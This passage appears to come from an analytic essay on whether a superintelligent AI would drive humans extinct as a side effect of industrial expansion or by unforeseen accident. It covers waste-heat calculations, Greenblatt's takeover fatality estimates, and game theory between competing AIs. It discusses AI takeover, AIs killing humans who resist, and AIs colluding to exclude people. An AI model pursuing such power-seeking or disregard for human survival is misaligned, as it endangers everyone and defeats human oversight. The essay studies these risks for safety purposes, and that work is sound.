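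The comparison with plastic shows that industry can produce this much material, but not that anyone makes these particular gases on that scale, or that a machine pursuing some other goal would have a reason to. As long as people monitor the atmosphere and control the factories, they would also have many years to notice the gases building up and stop it. The RAND team was therefore probably right that nobody would do this by accident with today's industry. However, their scenario was malicious geoengineering, so they did not examine an AI that rebuilds the planet's industry for its own purposes.

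If an indifferent AI no longer needed people and its factories emitted one of these gases, it would not capture the gas for their sake. It might capture it for its own reasons, perhaps because a hotter planet makes computers harder to cool. If it released the gas instead, it would probably know the consequences, since a team of three people could work out that a few hundred megatons would make the Earth uninhabitable.

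Vermeer opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its likely benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, improving pandemic surveillance and restricting the most potent greenhouse gases. Restricting these gases would help against a careless producer as well as a malicious one, as long as people could still enforce the restriction.

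## Industrial growth that makes the Earth uninhabitable

The RAND study left out the case of an AI that has nothing against anyone but keeps building. Such an AI might keep adding computers, power plants to run them and factories to make them until people could no longer live alongside them. It would predict the deaths but not aim at them, so they would be a foreseen side effect. If this could happen, step 4 of the foresight argument is false, and so is the stronger conclusion.

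### Why an indifferent AI might not leave people alone

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argued that a machine with no interest in people would still have several reasons to go out of its way to kill them.

Living things contain energy, and an AI could burn the biosphere to build a little faster. Soares, working from memory and not having checked the figure for years, put the energy in a square metre of the biosphere at about ten times what a solar collector of that size gathers in a day. The Sun has vastly more energy, but the AI can take both, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than harvesting it takes. If the AI also surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere, the Earth freezes, even if the AI has no use for the Earth.

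Soares added that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival. He thought the AI would find it easier to take people apart than to watch them closely enough to prevent this.

The clearest example of a foreseen side effect is the Earth freezing because an AI takes the sunlight for its own use, since the AI would gain nothing from the cold itself. Killing people to prevent a rival, by contrast, is a means to an end, and burning them as fuel is too similar to count as a side effect.

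Soares responded to the objection that people haven't killed all the cows by saying that nobody yet knows how to turn a cow's matter into something more useful than a cow. Horses are a less reassuring precedent, because their numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and most of those that remain are alive because some people like them. He concluded that people would be safe with an AI that liked having them around, but he thought nobody knew how to build one.

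Yudkowsky and Soares developed the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives their version of PauseAI's point about animal habitats. Most people would prefer orangutans to thrive, but people still clear the orangutans' forests for the land. This example is more worrying than the one about ants under the reservoir, because people destroy the forests despite caring a little about orangutans, while the dam builder doesn't care about ants at all.

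One page of the book's online supplement, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, says the most likely outcome is an AI that "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end" and wipes out humanity in the process. Another, *Its Favorite Things*, adds that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so an AI would have little practical reason to keep them. Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

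The book's own story combines industrial growth with a deliberate attack. According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for Lawfare, the fictional AI starts a pandemic before it covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, so industrial growth only completes the extinction.

### How much heat people could stand

A Dyson sphere would come late in any such expansion. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that machines could dismantle Mercury for solar collectors in 31 years, doing most of the work in the last few. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares's essay, thought it more important and more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrialisation would ruin the Earth's climate first.

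Heat is the simplest by-product, because no filter can remove it. Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster when it is warmer. The figures that follow come from simple arithmetic, not a climate model.

People use about 20 terawatts of power, which is 0.04 watts per square metre when spread over the Earth's surface of 510 million square kilometres. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre from the Sun, so today's industry adds very little. But ten doublings would multiply energy use by 1,024, and it would then add about 40 watts per square metre.

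The radiation that a body gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Seen from space, the Earth radiates like a body at 255 kelvins (−18 °C), so the warming needed to get rid of the extra heat is

warming = 255 × [((240 + added heat) ÷ 240)^(1/4) − 1]

For 40 watts per square metre this gives about 10 degrees.

| Doublings of energy use | Energy use (terawatts) | Added heat (watts per square metre) | Warming before feedbacks (°C) |
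|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 640 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 5,120 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 10,240 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 20,480 | 40 | 10 |
| 11 | 40,960 | 80 | 19 |

The actual warming would probably be much greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The oceans would delay the warming but not prevent it.

The body cools itself by sweating, which stops working when the air is too hot and humid. Scientists measure the combination of heat and humidity by wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth. Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, argued that nobody could survive a wet-bulb temperature above 35 °C for long, even in the shade. They calculated that some regions would begin to exceed this limit if the world warmed by about 7 °C, and that most of the places where people now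 live would exceed it at 11 or 12 °C of warming. The real limit may be lower. Vecellio and colleagues (2022) found that the body temperatures of young, healthy adults began to climb uncontrollably at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C in humid conditions, and at lower wet-bulb temperatures in dry heat.

Ten doublings would therefore make much of the inhabited world deadly, but the heat alone would not kill everyone. People could move towards the poles or stay in air-conditioned buildings, if they still had food and electricity. An eleventh or twelfth doubling would leave far fewer places where people could survive.

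Industry that grows by 2 per cent a year takes about 350 years to double ten times. Factories that build more factories could double industry every year and reach ten doublings in ten years. Most of the damage would come in the last two years, when warming would rise from under 3 degrees to 10.

The figures apply mainly to nuclear power or energy beamed down from space, because solar panels add no heat when they capture sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. An AI that relied on solar panels would warm the Earth less, but it would need far more land, and people might starve for lack of farmland.

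Heat is also a problem for computers. Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the Earth's finite heat capacity will become the ultimate bottleneck in the coming decades. An AI would then have its own reason to stop building on Earth or move its industry into space. But this would protect people only if the machines reached their heat limit before people did, and computer chips routinely run at temperatures that would kill a person.

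### The cost of sparing people

An AI could keep the Earth livable by building more slowly at first and putting its hottest industry in space. In his reply to Soares, Christiano complained that the essay never estimated how much an AI would give up by doing this, and he thought the amount was tiny. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. He thought sparing people would delay it by closer to a month than a year, or by only hours or days if, as is commonly thought at MIRI, a superintelligence would transform technology almost overnight.

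An AI that valued every month equally would lose about one part in 60 billion by waiting a month, because the Sun will keep shining for about 5 billion years, or 60 billion months.

The decision then comes down to a comparison:

spare people if value placed on their survival > cost of sparing

Suppose an AI expects to collect a trillion units of resources, and keeping the Earth livable means giving up a billionth of them, or 1,000 units. If it is completely indifferent to people, it builds at full speed to gain the 1,000 units. If it values human survival at 2,000 units, only 0.0000002 per cent of the total, it waits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem showed that a machine will sacrifice whatever its goal omits, but by Christiano's estimate, the goal needs to give human survival only a tiny weight for the machine to preserve it.

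Christiano pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on preserving the environment, on avoiding the deaths of strangers they mostly don't care about, and on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI's preferences would probably be messy too, and it would have dealt with people throughout its development. He therefore found it hard to be confident that it wouldn't care about them at all. He acknowledged that a slight wish for people to die would be just as decisive.

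Christiano thought an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. But he ranked pure indifference, where an AI kills people only because it wants the resources, below several other causes.

### Why slight concern might not be enough

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) estimates that sparing the Earth would mean giving up about as little as Christiano estimated. Only 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light falls on the Earth, so the builder of a Dyson sphere would lose almost no energy by letting it through. Yudkowsky compared this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it but would still refuse, because being able to afford something is no reason to pay for it.

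The comparison is consistent with Christiano's view. Yudkowsky was answering people who think that the size of the solar system will keep the Earth safe, and he said that Arnault could spend the $77 if he wanted to. He also calculated that 800 gigawatts would power all 8 billion human bodies, at about 100 watts each. Both men think that whether an AI spares people depends on its preferences, but they disagree about how likely it is to have the right ones.

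Yudkowsky also did not expect people to be able to buy their sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but he replied that this result assumes both will continue to exist. As with the workers in the land example, keeping people alive may cost more than their work is worth.

He also rejected the hope that developers might build an easygoing superintelligence that took a little sunlight and stopped. Such an AI would earn less than a more ambitious one, so a company would build the ambitious one next. A lazy AI might also create a successor that wasn't lazy, because that would be less work than doing things itself.

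The book's supplement challenges Christiano more directly in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, which argues that an AI could care slightly about people without keeping them alive in any form they would want. It might preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to suit its taste, as people who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive. It might grant every human wish, including someone's wish for everyone to die. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, because they are the most numerous. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They argue that the AI has to care about people in exactly the right way, and that few of the possible ways of caring a little would qualify.

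This is a good argument against expecting a pleasant future, but a weaker one for extinction. In several of their examples people are still alive, although in a world they would hate. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on what slight regard for people would achieve, fits those examples better. It predicts that humanity will survive, but with a tiny share of the universe's resources and no control over its future. Soares himself told Christiano that he thought an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but he would count replacing people with an improved copy as killing them.

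A commenter on Soares's essay complained that he was conflating human deaths with the loss of control over distant galaxies. The commenter argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die, so telling them they almost certainly will, when the fear is partly about the galaxies, could mislead them. Soares denied misleading anyone. He said the essay was only about an AI with no concern for people at all, and that he thought the milder outcomes unlikely.

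There is also a problem with measuring concern as a share of resources. Suppose an AI could eventually reach a billion galaxies, and a month's delay would cost it one of them. That is a billionth of the total, but it is still a whole galaxy. If the AI values every galaxy equally, and values human survival at half a galaxy, it will let people die. Its concern is real but too small. An AI that cares less about each new galaxy the more it already has would choose differently. If it valued its galaxies by their logarithm, for example, the delay would cost it

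ln(10^9) − ln(10^9 − 1) ≈ 10^−9

and even a very small concern would outweigh that. Christiano's argument therefore works better for minds that can have enough of something. People are usually like this, which may be why a billionth sounds to us like nothing.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimated that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He counted drastically changing people without their consent as death, and he included any extinction that the takeover caused within 300 years.

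He distinguished three causes.

| Cause | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The AI wants to kill people or change them drastically | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The last row assumes that industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone. Together the chances of extinction come to a little under 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the total is

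25% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

or roughly half.

Industrial expansion accounts for more than half of his estimate of the risk of extinction. If he is right, extinction after a takeover would more likely be a foreseen side effect than something the AI aimed at.

His estimate for expansion depends on Christiano's argument. He expects that AIs with full power and no motive to keep people alive would kill them all, perhaps by boiling the oceans. But he thinks the delay needed to spare people would probably be less than a month and would use well under a billionth of the AIs' resources. He puts the chance of a small motive to spare people at 85 per cent, and the chance that such a motive would fail to save them at 20 per cent. This leaves about a 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68) that a small motive exists and is enough to save them. He then raises the odds of survival slightly, because the AIs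 might care much more than this or might not want to expand quickly.

The AI could spare people because of its own preferences, or because someone else would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt has in mind aliens that the AI might meet later, or distant civilisations that it never meets but expects to reward such behaviour. These possibilities are hard to assess, and the estimate is weaker for relying on them.

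A small motive to keep humans alive might fail in three ways. First, the AI might be impatient. If it valued each year 5 per cent less than the year before, waiting a month would lose it about 0.4 per cent of everything it wanted, which is 4 million times as much as a billionth. (Greenblatt notes that such an AI would also have less reason to take over, because much of the reward would come too late.) Second, it might be competing with other AIs. Third, it might neglect the task, since people and organisations are notoriously bad at small tasks that have nothing to do with their main work. A superintelligence might foresee that humans would die, intend to save them, and never act on that intention.

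An AI that cared enough to keep people alive might still not preserve the Earth. Greenblatt suggests that an AI could destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run the copies on computers, which might take only a trillionth of its resources. Humanity would not be extinct if people lived on in the shelter, but they would depend on the AI for the air they breathe.

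A commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepted his reasoning but not his 85 per cent estimate. The commenter imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 from each star it can use. Killing 8 billion people would lose it as much value as 8 million stars provide, so it would delay its expansion to avoid killing them. But the commenter gave only a 1 per cent chance that training would produce an AI like this, and no more than 10 to 15 per cent that an AI would care even slightly about people for any reason. The commenter argued that developers who could instil such a concern could probably have prevented the takeover too.

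Christiano countered that most people are slightly kind to weaker creatures even though evolution was not directed toward that result, so kindness can't require a great feat of engineering. Soares doubted that people were kind in the relevant sense, since they would rather improve other creatures than give them what they want. Humans were the only example either of them had, and one example is little evidence for estimating a probability.

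### Whether people would fight back

In 2026, John Clark Levin objected that Greenblatt gave too much weight to disasters that kill some people and spare the rest. He argued that people who learned that the oceans were about to boil would fight, and would either defeat the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them. Such a disaster would require an AI that cared about people enough to take power without killing them, but too little to mind killing billions of them afterwards, and Levin thought that few AIs would fit that description.

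He compared this to air crashes. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle would kill only half the passengers. Societies can also hold off a disaster for a while and then collapse all at once. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and hospitals can keep pandemic deaths low until they run out of beds.

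Levin gave a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence would kill less than 1 per cent of people, an 8 per cent chance that it would kill between 1 and 99 per cent, and a 29 per cent chance of extinction or the survival of only a tiny group in something like a zoo. These figures include futures in which no AI takes over. If an AI does take over, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's estimate of 50 per cent.

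Levin's objection affects how we should classify the deaths. If people resist and the AI kills them to stop the resistance, their deaths are a means to its plan. The AI started with an industrial project and no wish to hurt anyone, but it ends up aiming at extinction. The stronger conclusion still holds in this case, but it is not reassuring, because the intent to kill would arise from the project itself.

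But people can only fight if they notice in time and still have the power to do something. Greenblatt's estimate covers the period after the AIs have seized that power, when the decisive fight may already be over. He has also argued that successful coups are often nearly bloodless. In the heat example, where energy use doubles every year, warming would go from less than 3 degrees to 10 in about two years, though people would certainly notice the factories before then.

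Kraus thinks people would have more warning than they do in the book. In its story, nobody suspects that an AI started the pandemic, which he finds implausible in a world already familiar with powerful AI. He also expects job losses, autonomous weapons and other disruptions to alarm the public before a superintelligence exists.

Levin also doubted that a dangerous AI would be coolly rational. When today's models defy people, he wrote, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory or self-consciously malicious persona. A superintelligence with similar faults might not even consider what it would give up by sparing people. If he is right, calculations about billionths of a galaxy are of little use in predicting what it would do.

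### Rivals that can't stop

The argument so far assumes an AI with no competitors, which could spare people by accepting a short delay. Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because an AI with competitors can lose far more from the same delay. If every AI waits a few days, together they lose almost nothing, but if only one waits, its rival may end up with a much larger share of everything.

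Suppose two AIs, A and B, are competing for 100 units of resources. Each can either hold back enough to keep the Earth livable or expand as fast as possible. If they make the same choice, they get 50 units each. If only one expands, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each AI also values human survival at 5 units, but people survive only if both hold back. The table shows A's total first and B's second.

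| | B holds back | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 55, 55 | 20, 80 |
| A expands | 80, 20 | 50, 50 |

A does better by expanding whether B holds back (80 units rather than 55) or expands (50 rather than 20). The same is true of B. Both therefore expand, everyone dies, and each AI ends up with 50 units instead of the 55 it would have had if both had held back. Both could predict this outcome perfectly, though neither aimed at it and both would have preferred to avoid it.

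This is a more serious problem for step 4 than an indifferent machine, because these AIs do place some value on human survival. It is structural risk with AIs in place of companies. An AI with no rival would wait if it valued human survival at more than a billionth of its 100 units, or 0.0000001 units. With a rival, it has to value human survival at more than 30 units, 300 million times as much, before holding back can be the better choice, since 50 + 30 = 80.

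Even that isn't always enough. Suppose both AIs value human survival at 40 units, so that each gets 90 if both hold back. Holding back is now the better choice for A if it expects B to do the same, but not if it expects B to expand. If q is the probability that B holds back, A should hold back only when

90q + 20(1 − q) > 80q + 50(1 − q)

which simplifies to q > 0.75. An AI that is 70 per cent sure of its rival will expand and help to kill the people it cares about.

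Thompson hopes that people could move away from the greediest superintelligences. That may be realistic when the problem is taxes or wages, but every machine on the planet adds to the heat, so people can't escape it by moving.

The payoffs are invented, and they could change if one AI won so quickly that it had no serious rival. Soares told Christiano that he didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could easily gain a decisive advantage. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, reports that most other researchers are much less convinced of this. Even the proponents of AI 2027, a forecast that the review calls relatively extreme, expect several competing AIs to become more powerful over a period of years. If Soares is right, the winner would still give up very little by sparing people, and whether it did so would depend on its preferences. If he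 is wrong, people have more chances to intervene, but the AIs have more reason to hurry.

Second, the AIs might make a deal. If they could agree on a penalty of more than 25 units for expanding, neither would gain by expanding, because 80 − 25 = 55. Greenblatt counts competition as a danger only if the AIs can't coordinate, and superintelligent negotiators might be very good at coordinating. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to collude and exclude people. Collusion would make it harder for people to keep control, but it might also prevent the Earth from overheating. It would do so only if at least one of the AIs wanted people to live, since indifferent AIs would have no reason to include people in the agreement.

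Research on races between countries also focuses mainly on whether rivals can trust each other. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China to build highly capable AI would be dangerous in three ways. A country could lose the race, the race could start a war, and people could lose control of the AI. They consider loss of control the new danger, and it becomes more likely if each side cuts back on safety to get ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had already argued against racing in a 2025 paper.

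Rendall and colleagues write about governments, not superintelligent machines, but some of their points apply to both. Inspectors can count aircraft and missiles, whereas AI is hard to count and existing tests of its abilities are imprecise. Rivals are therefore likely to disagree about who is ahead, and each may fear that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. In the example with 40 units, this uncertainty could easily keep q below 0.75. But they also note that advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements and let countries make commitments they can't break.

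A race between countries would also make a race between AIs more likely, because each side would want its own powerful system and would have reason to deploy it first. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most intellectual tasks. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is bent on racing to superintelligence yet. They want the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race, since a country that would otherwise hold back may race if it believes its rival will.

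## A danger that nobody predicted

A superintelligence might kill everyone by running an experiment, or switching on a new kind of machine, that it wrongly believed to be safe. The deaths would be an accident that neither the AI nor its developers foresaw. An AI that covers the Earth with hot factories, by contrast, knows what they will do to people. Of the six cases, only the unforeseen accident directly threatens the weaker conclusion, that a superintelligence would not cause extinction without knowing it.

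Nobody has seen a superintelligence make a mistake, so the closest evidence comes from physicists who had to work out whether something new was safe before they tried it.

### The burning atmosphere and the lithium bomb

During the design of the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the explosion might heat the air enough for its nuclei to fuse. This would release more heat and fuse more nuclei, until the whole atmosphere burned. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. Arthur Compton, another leading physicist on the project, thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

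Teller and two co-authors set out the reassuring calculation in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would radiate away, and found that the losses always exceeded the gains. Where they had no measurements, they assumed the worst. For instance, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react very readily when they collided. The margin of safety shrank at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could make the air that hot. They still asked for more research, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

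They were right about the atmosphere. In 1979 the physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, and that the water would also have to contain 20 times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, as it does.

A calculation about a bomb turned out much worse in March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. About 40 per cent of the lithium in its fuel was lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute over particle colliders, explains that the designers' model left out the breakdown of lithium-7. When neutrons struck the lithium-7, it broke down and supplied extra fusion fuel. Because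 of the same omission, Castle Romeo, a later test in the series, reached 11 megatons, triple its predicted yield. This explanation may be incomplete, since the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that the exact reasons for the error were still classified.

Many people on Rongelap Atoll mistook the fallout for snow, played in it and ate it, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The fallout also landed on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the 23 crew later died.

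The designers of Castle Bravo were experts who understood the general theory and knew that the stakes were high. Their mistake was to assume that one ingredient, lithium-7, would do nothing. A superintelligence might well have questioned that assumption, and it could have tested it by firing fast neutrons at a small sample, but only if it first suspected that the assumption might be wrong.

### What a very small probability is worth

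According to Daniel Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine*, the theorists supposedly lowered their estimate of the odds of igniting the atmosphere to three in a million before the first nuclear test. The experimentalists knew the real odds could be much higher, because the calculations might contain an error or leave something out.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

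P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

They assume a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, 1,000 times the report's own figure. The table applies the same two assumptions to other estimates.

| Probability in the report | Probability after allowing for a flawed argument |
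|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | just over 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10^40 | 1 in a million |

The correction hardly matters for a risk of 1 in 100, but it dominates the smaller ones. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who helped to review the safety of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), gave a talk at Oxford in which he put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 1 in 10^40. That figure is like the one in the last row. By the formula, an estimate that small is no more reassuring than an estimate of 1 in a billion unless the argument behind it is also more reliable.

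People worried that colliders might create a black hole, release a form of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself, or make empty space collapse into a lower-energy state. The usual answer is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, many of them more energetic, without destroying the Moon. An influential analysis for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, used this argument to put the risk from such matter below two in a billion per year.

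Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in that analysis. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be

1 − 0.9999^30 ≈ 0.3 per cent

which is more than a million times the estimated risk. A flaw did turn up in the reasoning. In 2005, after the machine had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. If such disasters were common, the only people around to consider the question would be those on the few planets that had been lucky. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and arrived at a risk below one in a trillion per year. The argument had been unsound, but the machine was apparently even safer than its reviewers had said.

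So a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean there is any danger. The hardest number to estimate in the formula is P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is for the LHC. Someone who thinks it is one in a trillion can dismiss the problem. Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils because nobody can describe how dropping one would cause a disaster, so it wouldn't apply to a new technology with a known way to go wrong.

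### The errors that intelligence would remove

Ord and colleagues describe three ways an argument can fail. The calculations may contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. The model may leave out something that the theory covers, like the lithium-7 in Castle Bravo. Or the theory may be inadequate. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was far too low, partly because nobody had yet discovered radioactive decay, which also heats the Earth.

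Suppose a team of people has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake in the calculations, a 1 per cent chance of using a bad model and a 0.1 per cent chance of relying on an inadequate theory. The chance that the argument is flawed is then

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 2.1 per cent

If a superintelligence eliminated the first two kinds of mistake, this figure would fall by a factor of 20, to 0.1 per cent, which is still a million times as large as a risk of one in a billion. A superintelligence would presumably improve the theories too, but the main uncertainty is how far it could do so by thinking alone.

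In his exchange with Aaronson, Steven Pinker argued that speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science by as much, because discoveries depend on particle accelerators, laboratories and clinical trials, which produce data "at a rate set by the world". Aaronson agreed that the simulated Einstein he had imagined, who thinks 1,000 times as fast as the original, would have an excruciating wait for the results of experiments.

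Pinker used the point to argue that there will be no all-powerful superintelligence and no existential threat from one. But it also undermines the foresight argument. If an AI has to learn about the world by trying things, it will sometimes act before it knows what will happen, so we can rely less on its predictions to protect us.

A very intelligent machine might at least notice that its theories conflicted with other evidence. Many geologists of Kelvin's day thought the rocks had taken much longer to form than his estimate of the Earth's age allowed. If Kelvin had been more careful, he could have concluded that his argument was missing something, even without knowing what. An AI in that position would have good reason to put a high probability on its argument being wrong.

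It could also look for several arguments for safety that would all have to be wrong for a disaster to happen. Mangano and Steven Giddings did this in their 2008 study of the LHC. They argued that any black holes the collider made should evaporate almost at once. If that was wrong, the surviving black holes should keep an electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would have got stuck in the Earth long ago, and the Earth is still here. If that was wrong too, either black holes would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

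If each of three arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But if one flaw in ten comes from a mistake all three share, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. Shared mistakes could be a serious weakness for an AI that asks a thousand copies of itself to check its work. The copies would catch random errors, but if the original had never thought of lithium-7 as a fuel, they might not either.

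### Chaos and the length of a forecast

Some things would be hard to predict even with a perfect theory. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially:

error after time t = initial error × e^(λt)

where λ is the growth rate. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, so

length of useful forecast = ln(tolerable error ÷ initial error) ÷ λ

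Because of the logarithm, measuring the present 1,000 times as accurately doesn't make the forecast 1,000 times as long. It adds a fixed amount of time:

ln(1,000) ÷ λ ≈ 6.9 ÷ λ

If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day, and the thousandfold improvement adds about ten days. Another thousandfold improvement adds ten more. Today's weather forecasts are less accurate after about ten days than a guess based on past averages, so under these assumptions, instruments a million times as good would extend useful forecasts to about a month. The improvements couldn't continue forever, because quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can know the positions and speeds of atoms, and chaos can magnify that uncertainty until it affects the forecast.

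This limit is less relevant to extinction than it might seem, because the dangers in the previous two sections, waste heat and greenhouse gases, depend on averages. We can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day next year. Similarly, an AI could know that several hundred megatons of a gas would make the Earth uninhabitable without knowing where the wind would carry it.

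But averages can be unpredictable too. Some chaotic systems can settle into more than one pattern of behaviour, and tiny differences at the start determine which. If the Earth's climate had one state that people could live in and another that they could not, an AI might be unable to tell which one a large project would produce. Human behaviour could also be hard to predict. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, although it is unclear how much this affects what people do. If it matters, even a superintelligence might not know whether a frightened government would respond to its project by launching nuclear weapons.

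An AI that understood chaos would know that it couldn't make these forecasts. It would be like someone rolling a die, who can't predict the next number but knows that each has a one-in-six chance. If it went ahead and everyone died, it would have been reckless in the legal sense, rather than mistaken. A reaction missing from a model is more dangerous in this respect, because the AI would have no sign that its forecast was uncertain.

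### Acting without a forecast

People deal with unpredictable weather mainly by building houses that can withstand it. A superintelligence could similarly choose plans that would be safe under any forecast. If it didn't know whether a project would tip the climate into a lethal state, it could pick another project. This is probably the best defence of the foresight argument against the problem of chaos, but it works only if the machine knows which forecasts it can't trust and cares enough about the outcome to give up the riskier plan.

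An AI can also control some systems without being able to predict them far ahead. A good pinball player can't calculate where the ball will be after a dozen bounces, but she can keep it in play by hitting it whenever it comes near. The sensitivity that makes chaotic systems hard to predict can even help, since small nudges at the right moments can have large effects. But the AI would have to keep watching and nudging, and it would lose control if the system changed faster than the AI could respond, or if the AI had released something it couldn't take back. For example, if it released a gas that stays in the air for 1,000 years, it would have plenty of time to notice a problem but might have no way to fix it.

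The third option is to experiment on a small scale. This would have exposed the mistake about lithium-7, but not every danger appears in a small sample. According to the 1946 report, a small pocket of hot air would lose its energy to its surroundings too quickly for a nuclear reaction to spread. Heating a litre of air and watching it cool would therefore have shown little about what would happen in a much larger volume.

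Some dangers also take too long to appear, or appear where nobody thought to look. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants from about 1930 because safety tests had correctly shown that they were neither poisonous nor flammable. Those tests did not cover effects on the ozone layer, and chemists realised only in 1974 that the gases could destroy it.

Ord and colleagues suggest using small accidents to check estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. The method that produces such an estimate will often also predict how many smaller accidents there should be. If those happen ten times as often as predicted, the estimate for the catastrophe is probably wrong too. This check would help an AI if there were a long record of similar projects, but not if the project were the first of its kind.

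### How much risk an AI would accept

Once it had done all the tests it thought worthwhile, the AI would still have to decide whether to go ahead. Suppose it expects to obtain 100 units of whatever it values if it leaves an experiment alone, and 101 if the experiment succeeds. If the experiment fails, it destroys the AI along with everyone else, and the AI gets nothing. When p is the probability of failure, the AI does better by going ahead only if

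(1 − p) × (present value + gain) > present value

which means

p < gain ÷ (present value + gain)

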